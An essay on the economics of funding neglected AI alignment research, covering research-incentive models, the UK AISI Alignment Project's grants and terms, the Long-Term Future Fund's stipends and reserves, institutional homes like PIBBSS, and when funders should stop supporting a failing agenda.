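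Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory, where people ran an imaginary lemonade stand for 20 rounds and could experiment with its location. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that 80% of those whose contract tolerated early failure and rewarded later success ended up at the best location. The figure was 60% for those on a fixed wage and 40% for those on ordinary performance pay. Security therefore helped, but adding a reward for later success helped more, and a tenured salary is closer to the fixed wage.

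The model supports holdouts less than it may seem to. In the example, a sensible researcher drops the new method after one failure, but a holdout may continue after ten. Manso also finds that researchers need prompt feedback to explore well, but alignment theorists may wait years to learn whether a definition was any good. The model supports funding researchers long enough to find out whether an idea works, which may take a long time in theoretical work, but not indefinitely.

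The threat of losing funding can be useful because, in Manso's model, it discourages idleness. It also discourages exploration, so its overall effect depends on whether the researcher is more tempted to idle or to do mainstream work. Someone who loves an unfashionable agenda may have little interest in mainstream work, so a funder could probably review their progress without driving them towards it. Leniency should matter most for people who find the agenda promising but would leave it to protect their careers.

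Some funders might prefer to start many projects and stop most of them early. Nintil discusses a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues that supports this as a way to get more breakthroughs. But the model assumes that the projects already exist. If researchers propose slow, ambitious work only when they expect enough time to finish it, a funder known for stopping projects early won't receive those proposals.

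### Results are visible, effort is not

Gross and Bergstrom (2024) argue in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* that scientists can't simply agree to reward each other for taking risks, because the people who decide careers see publications but not the effort behind them. A failed risky project can therefore be mistaken for idleness, as Brogaard and colleagues noted of tenured economists.

To motivate scientists to work, the profession has to give larger rewards to those who publish than to those who don't, which also penalises anyone whose risky project fails. Very large rewards for major discoveries could restore the incentive to take risks, but they would leave many hard-working scientists with little income or recognition. Scientists in the model dislike that prospect, so they choose a more equal system and do safer work.

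In one of Gross and Bergstrom's numerical examples, r is the chance that a scientist working at full effort produces nothing publishable. A publishable result is worth r on average, so riskier projects have more valuable successes. The expected value of a project is therefore r(1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 when r = 0.5. Under the rewards that scientists would choose for themselves, it falls by about 19%, to about 0.203, because they take less risk and work less hard. The size of the loss depends on the assumptions.

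The model treats all scientists as alike and gives each a single project. Real researchers can combine a risky project with a safe one, as Kosoy does to some extent by publishing ordinary learning theory. But someone who wanted to work full-time on a problem that might yield nothing would still face the main conflict.

Gross and Bergstrom also find that the distortion disappears if others can see how hard a researcher works, even if they can't see how risky the work is. The profession could then pay everyone who worked hard the same amount, regardless of the results. This suggests that a holdout's funder should look at the work itself, including failed proofs and abandoned definitions, as well as the list of papers. Institutes can do this easily because colleagues see each other's attempts every week. An independent theorist could send a funder regular notes.

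Close contact has drawbacks, though. The Rockefeller Foundation's science officers used to visit researchers in their laboratories and homes, which Nintil points out is so time-consuming that it tends to favour a small elite. Scientists may not want the attention either. Bergstrom says in FQxI's *Risky Business* that billing for hours, as lawyers do, might give scientists more security, but he adds, "I don't want anybody looking over my shoulder and counting face time."

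Publication reforms are less promising for theory. Some journals now accept studies before the results are known, if reviewers approve the design. Gross and Bergstrom note that this suits surveys and clinical trials better than mathematical work, and that requiring advance approval could disadvantage researchers whose beliefs are outside the mainstream.

### The cost of changing someone's subject

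Funders can also try to pay scientists to move to a neglected topic. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when NIH asked for applications on particular subjects, and found that even a small change of direction took a lot of money. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the paper, which found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a difference Myers described as qualitatively small, took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

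Scientists applied for funding mainly when the topic was already close to their own work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the requested topic raised a scientist's likelihood of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money offered mattered much less.

It may therefore be cheaper to keep someone on an unfashionable agenda than to recruit someone to it, since a person already working on it has learned the subject and given up other directions. This is an inference, because Myers studied biomedical scientists deciding whether to apply for money on a new topic, not theorists deciding whether to leave an old one. The million-dollar figure should not be applied to people without laboratories.

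Suppose a theorist costs a funder $150,000 a year, and a replacement would need an extra $100,000 a year for five years to change subject. Leaving a one-year gap between grants would save $150,000 but risk a $500,000 loss, so it would make financial sense only if the chance of losing the theorist were below 30%. The chance could easily be higher for someone with no savings and a good outside offer, and the calculation ignores the year of lost research.

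Recruiting a researcher can be cheap when their field is already close to the agenda. Murfet had a background in algebraic geometry, which singular learning theory uses, so he was much closer to it than most alignment researchers were. A doctoral student who has not settled on a subject should also have less to give up. Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants seemed more productive, possibly by enough to repay the extra cost. A funder choosing between a researcher who has stayed with the agenda and a strong recruit would therefore have to compare the work each is likely to do as well as what each would cost.

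## How alignment funders pay for neglected work: the Alignment Project and small grants

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which seems mostly to pay established researchers to apply their skills to alignment for a year or two. The Long-Term Future Fund, which also funds alignment work, gives smaller sums to individuals, many of whom have no employer.

### Sixty projects from 800 applications

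UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About one application in thirteen succeeded. By then new backers had brought the total to £27 million, which would average £450,000 per project if it all went to the first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

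The Alignment Project's £27 million, or about $36 million, was a lot of money for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year, a third as much. But the £27 million is less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving later offered to Resolution alone.

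AISI and three grant-winning institutions have announced details of eight of the 60 awards. Academics lead seven of the projects, and Bengio's nonprofit LawZero received the eighth award. Universities probably publicize their grants more than independent researchers do, so academics may lead a smaller share of all 60.

Several of the academics came from outside alignment. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences, and whether designing it to forget some things would make it easier to control. The Stanford physicist Eva Silverstein and her colleague Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of solution training will reach. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two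 more Stanford projects. Ben Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi leads a study of what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Amii (2026), a Canadian research institute, reports awards to two of its researchers, who both hold national research chairs.

These people take little career risk. If Bergemann's project fails, he still has a named chair at Yale and can go back to ordinary economics. Their move into alignment also takes little effort away from other alignment work, as was true of Murfet's move from algebraic geometry.

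Much of the money will probably pay for junior staff. Suppose a £450,000 grant covers two postdocs for two years, at £90,000 a year each including overheads. The remaining £90,000 covers the professor's time and other costs. When the grant ends, the professor returns to a permanent job and the postdocs look for new ones. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany says its award will support five researchers full-time for two years. AISI will also pay doctoral students for their work on a project but does not intend to fund a whole four-year doctorate.

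### Terms that suit people with secure posts

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months. The lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host organisation throughout the project, which rules out most doctoral students. AISI welcomes independent researchers and usually pairs them with an organisation that manages the grant. It is less likely to approve career changers without evidence of successful work in the field.

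AISI pays monthly in arrears, so the host must spend the money first. A two-year grant of £450,000 averages £18,750 a month. A university can easily advance this, but a two-person nonprofit might struggle. In exceptional cases, AISI may make one payment in advance. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the funding agreement ends.

In February 2026 the British government announced in a press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that a second round of Alignment Project grants would open that summer. AISI now says on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. When a grant runs out, a professor can carry on more slowly with one student, but a full-time researcher who relied on it for a salary would have to find another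 funder or another job.

### Whether the selection favours neglected agendas

UK AISI assesses each proposal for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver, and a proposal must pass on all five. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* defines a feasible proposal as one with clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes. An actionable proposal has "clear, tangible outputs" and takes account of what industry or regulators need.

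Early work on logical induction would have had difficulty passing these tests. In 2013 MIRI's researchers could not have told a funder which definition they would arrive at, or that the work would take three years, a year longer than AISI's recommended maximum. The innovation test could also count against a holdout, because AISI asks for work that goes beyond incremental improvements. Demski described his 2025 paper on tiling as incremental, but an agenda with one main researcher needs papers like that to keep going.

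*The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says that AISI deliberately chose research areas it thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates". AISI says it has no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits, and it accepts research papers as a project's output. Before the final assessment, shortlisted applicants spend several weeks improving their proposals with an AISI researcher, who then has no vote on them. This should help people who have a good idea but don't know how to present it to an alignment funder. AISI also funded LawZero's Scientist AI, one of the smallest agendas in Arb Research's count.

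The process therefore probably favours neglected subjects where someone can already state a manageable problem. Kosoy's list of open mathematical questions would suit it quite well, but Wentworth would find it hard to describe his search for a tractable next step in a 500-word statement of deliverables.

Wentworth would rather alignment had no government money than a lot of it. He expects that officials who cannot judge the work would defer to whoever seems to be an expert, and that weak projects would become so common that good researchers would have trouble finding each other. A critic replied that universities support plenty of specialised research that politicians don't understand, and that France's many permanent, publicly funded posts help explain its success in pure mathematics. Wentworth was responding to an imagined budget of $100 billion a year, so his worry about weak projects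 hardly applies to 60 grants chosen with the help of expert reviewers. His worry about deferring to experts is more relevant, since reviewers who share the field's assumptions may well reject proposals that depend on different ones.

### OpenAI's £5.6 million

OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, which is 21% of the total and would pay for about twelve average grants. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only lets AISI fund more projects that experts have already vetted. It also says it wants to support work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working as AI improves, including theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans.

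OpenAI's account is plausible for the first round, because it joined after applications had closed. But AISI's guidance allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria, so a backer that joined before a future round could have more influence. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the fund, so OpenAI is not the only company with a commercial interest in what researchers conclude about AI.

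Dependence on future money is a more serious concern. If OpenAI declined to pay again, the fund would have to replace a fifth of its budget. A researcher hoping for a second grant might hesitate to publish severe criticism of the company, even if nobody at OpenAI would read the application. AISI could reduce this worry by collecting several years of company money in advance, so that no backer could withdraw over a particular result.

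### Small grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund has accepted applications year-round. Its $35,000 grant to Wentworth in 2021 was fairly typical. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees who asked not to have public reports received $1.41 million, an average of about $27,000 each. The fund has said the usual stipend is about $100,000 a year, so $27,000 would pay for roughly three months.

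As a rule of thumb, the fund has offered new and unproven grantees about 70% of what it expects they would earn in industry. The newcomer in the earlier examples, who could earn $130,000, would get $91,000 and give up $39,000 a year. They would also have to find a job when the grant ended.

When the fund explained this rule on a public forum, someone asked why it did not match academic pay instead. One person replied that professors also receive prestige, tenure and authority over their graduate students, so a fund that can offer only money has to compete more like an industrial employer. The same person found that a computer science professor at Berkeley earned over $300,000 before any consulting, so academic pay isn't always lower.

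Suppose a researcher would accept $30,000 a year less for a permanent post than for a temporary one. A funder offering a temporary post would then have to pay $30,000 a year more than the permanent salary to make it equally attractive. Even then, the agenda would not get the lasting support that tenure provides, because the extra pay stops when the grant ends.

The fund's finances have been uncertain too. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while the money available for this kind of work fell. In July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending at its recent rate. It put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the applications it would otherwise have funded. Its median response time over the previous sixteen months had been 29 days, but one person who applied that April reported hearing nothing for four months despite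 sending two emails, by which time someone living on savings could easily have given up.

By late 2024 the fund argued that it needed well over $1 million a year. It estimated that $1 million pays for about ten person-years. If it spent half on training and career changes, the other half would support between two and five full-time independent researchers. It also planned to make fewer grants to beginners and more to people in mid-career or with some training, because programmes such as MATS had taken over much of the work of supporting beginners. This should help a theorist who has just finished a fellowship and has no position lined up.

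### What each kind of support changes

Funders can make researchers less likely to end up with nothing to show, or reduce what those researchers lose if that happens, but most kinds of support solve only part of the problem.

| Support | How it lowers career cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Salary for several years | Allows more time to produce a result or plan a move | Mainstream skills may go out of date |
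| Bridge money when a post ends | Replaces pay during a job search | Employers may still not want the researcher's skills |
| An institutional home | Provides colleagues who can improve the work and vouch for it | The institute may close or change direction |
| Paid return to mainstream work | Shortens the search for a good job | The agenda is just as likely to fail |
| Prizes | Give outsiders a reason to notice a result | The researcher still has to live until then |

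The newcomer who founded an agenda had an 80% chance of losing $260,000, or two years' pay, so the expected career cost was $208,000. If a funder promises $65,000 in bridge money in case the agenda fails, the possible loss falls to $195,000 and the expected career cost to $156,000. On average, the funder pays $52,000 and the researcher's cost falls by the same amount, but the promise is still useful to someone without savings.

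The funder could instead spend the same $65,000 on a six-month placement with an empirical alignment team. If this cuts the time without ordinary pay from two years to one, the researcher receives $65,000 that year instead of $130,000, so the loss is $65,000 and the career cost falls to $52,000. The funder still pays $52,000 on average but reduces the career cost by $156,000. The result depends on an invented assumption about how well placements work, but it suggests that paying for a placement could be better value than paying someone to wait. The Long-Term Future Fund has mostly paid people to move into work on existential risk, but a similar grant could pay a theorist to learn experimental methods.

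Prizes are a poor substitute for a salary because only an enormous one would compensate a newcomer for the harm to their career. Smaller prizes for intermediate problems could be more useful, since they give the theorists who win them something to show employers who know nothing about the agenda.

An institutional home can support researchers for years, but it may drift towards work that is easier to fund. In 2024 Ryan Kidd of MATS gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that helps researchers from other fields bring their ideas to AI safety. He wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that the field needed "a home for 'weird ideas'" as its large funders moved away from agent foundations. He thought people who connect theory with experiments might need 12 to 24 months to develop, whereas MATS then lasted ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. There were also few jobs for such people. He mainly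 worried that PIBBSS might be turning towards mainstream research on the inner workings of AI models.

Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, replied that she had not been entirely happy with its research after the first two years. She had seen many intriguing theories fail to become useful because nothing forced the researchers to make testable predictions. She wanted PIBBSS to develop an idea from its earliest stage until it had enough evidence to attract support elsewhere. Adam Scholl, another commenter, wondered whether a programme that valued quick feedback from present-day systems would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon. Lucas Teixeira, the research director, thought it would have, and said he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from the practical technology of their day.

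Both sides have a point. Carnot's theory of heat engines plainly drew in part on real engines, but a theorist studying systems that don't exist yet has no working example to study. An institute could reasonably ask theorists to look for tests without requiring each to find one within a year.

### The Alignment Fellowship

Grant applications also take time and may influence what people choose to study. *Alignment Fellowship* proposed paying about three people for two years each to work on whatever they liked. The model was the Thiel Fellowship, which the proposal says paid $200,000. Members of the Alignment Forum would each have one vote, which they could delegate, and the three people with the most votes would win.

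Unconditional support was a popular idea. One commenter had paid about $12,000 for a mathematician to study for roughly a year. During that time, the mathematician found "glitch tokens", strings of text that make language models behave strangely. The commenter thought the motivation that comes from being trusted was very valuable.

Most of the criticism was about the vote. Commenters expected it to become a popularity contest, with researchers campaigning for support instead of working and self-promoters joining the forum to win money. Good researchers may also be poor judges of who else will do good research.

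A vote is an especially bad way to choose holdouts, since an unfashionable agenda has few supporters by definition. Even under proportional voting, a fellowship with three places guarantees one only to a group with more than a quarter of the votes. It would need 20 places to guarantee one to an agenda with 5% support.

Commenters suggested several alternatives. One was to use prediction markets to guess which proposals a trusted expert such as Yudkowsky or Wentworth would choose, and let the expert veto the results. Someone objected that the market would reproduce that expert's blind spots. Another suggestion was to have roughly ten independent-minded people nominate candidates without knowing who the other nominators were. This seems the most promising for neglected work, because a candidate would need to impress only one nominator to be considered. But the donor would still have to make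 the final choice, which the proposal's author did not feel qualified to do.

There was also disagreement about the amount. One commenter recommended about $75,000 a year, or a safety net of $20,000 to $25,000 a year for three years that many more people could call on. At $25,000 a year, $1 million would cover 13 people for three years if they all drew the full amount, or 53 if only a quarter of them did. But someone with a family in London or Berkeley could hardly live on that, so the safety net would favour people with few commitments or money of their own.

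### Ten people for one year or two for five

At $100,000 a year, $1 million pays for ten people for one year, five for two years or two for five years. If a theory takes three years to produce anything that others can judge, all ten people on one-year grants may have to apply for renewal with no results to show. The two five-year grants allow enough time, but their success depends heavily on choosing the right people.

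A funder could also spend $1 million supporting four people for one year and then two of them for three more years. That is better if the first year shows who is likely to succeed. If it doesn't, the funder will probably keep the two whose work is easiest to present.

Bridge money makes short grants safer without reducing their number very much. Suppose each one-year grant comes with up to six months' extra pay for anyone who cannot find another post, and 40% of people need all of it while the rest need none. The average cost rises from $100,000 to $120,000, so $1 million supports eight people instead of ten. Most researchers would probably prefer an eight in ten chance of a grant with bridge money to a guaranteed grant without it.

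### Prolonging an agenda that has failed

The main objection to protected money is that it can keep people on an agenda long after they should have stopped. Researchers may become attached to their work, and a guaranteed salary removes one reason to admit that it isn't making progress. Long support also does researchers some harm if they spend those years learning skills nobody else wants.

How long a funder should wait depends on how quickly a sound agenda would normally produce results. Suppose an agenda starts with a 10% chance of being sound. If a sound agenda has a 30% chance of a visible success each year, five years without one lower the chance that the agenda is sound to 1.8%. If the yearly chance of success is only 10%, the same five years lower it to 6.2%. A funder might sensibly stop in the first case and continue in the second, even though the two agendas have the same record.

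Fixed terms limit how much money a funder can waste. Two theorists on five-year grants would cost $1 million in total, even if both achieved nothing. Before the grant starts, the researcher can also write down what would count as failure, and by when, much as Christiano did for ARC, so that it is harder to reinterpret the forecast later.

Outside review is useful too, but the choice of reviewers matters. People who work on the agenda have an interest in its survival, and people from the main lines of work may dislike it for the same reasons they never joined. A panel could include a mathematician with no stake in alignment, an alignment researcher who doubts the agenda, and someone who understands it well but has left. The panel should see failed attempts as well as papers. If a review ends support, the funder can still pay the researcher something while they look for another job, as the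 Howard Hughes Medical Institute does for two years.

Ordinary project grants can prolong failed work as well. AISI checks at the end whether a project has met all its agreed outcomes. If a team cannot finish, AISI may stop the funding or ask for part of it back unless there are valid reasons. Someone who realises after six months that the approach is hopeless therefore has some reason to carry on and deliver the promised papers. AISI could remove that incentive by stating in advance that good evidence against the approach is a valid reason to stop.

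Funders may do better still to protect the researcher instead of the agenda. A fellow who can change subject without losing pay has less reason to defend a failing idea. Matolcsi feared he would find no other job, and bridge money or a paid placement might have let him leave ARC sooner. But the same freedom lets people leave a promising agenda, as Demski warned his donors he might, so a funder who wants that agenda to survive would need to support more than one person on it.
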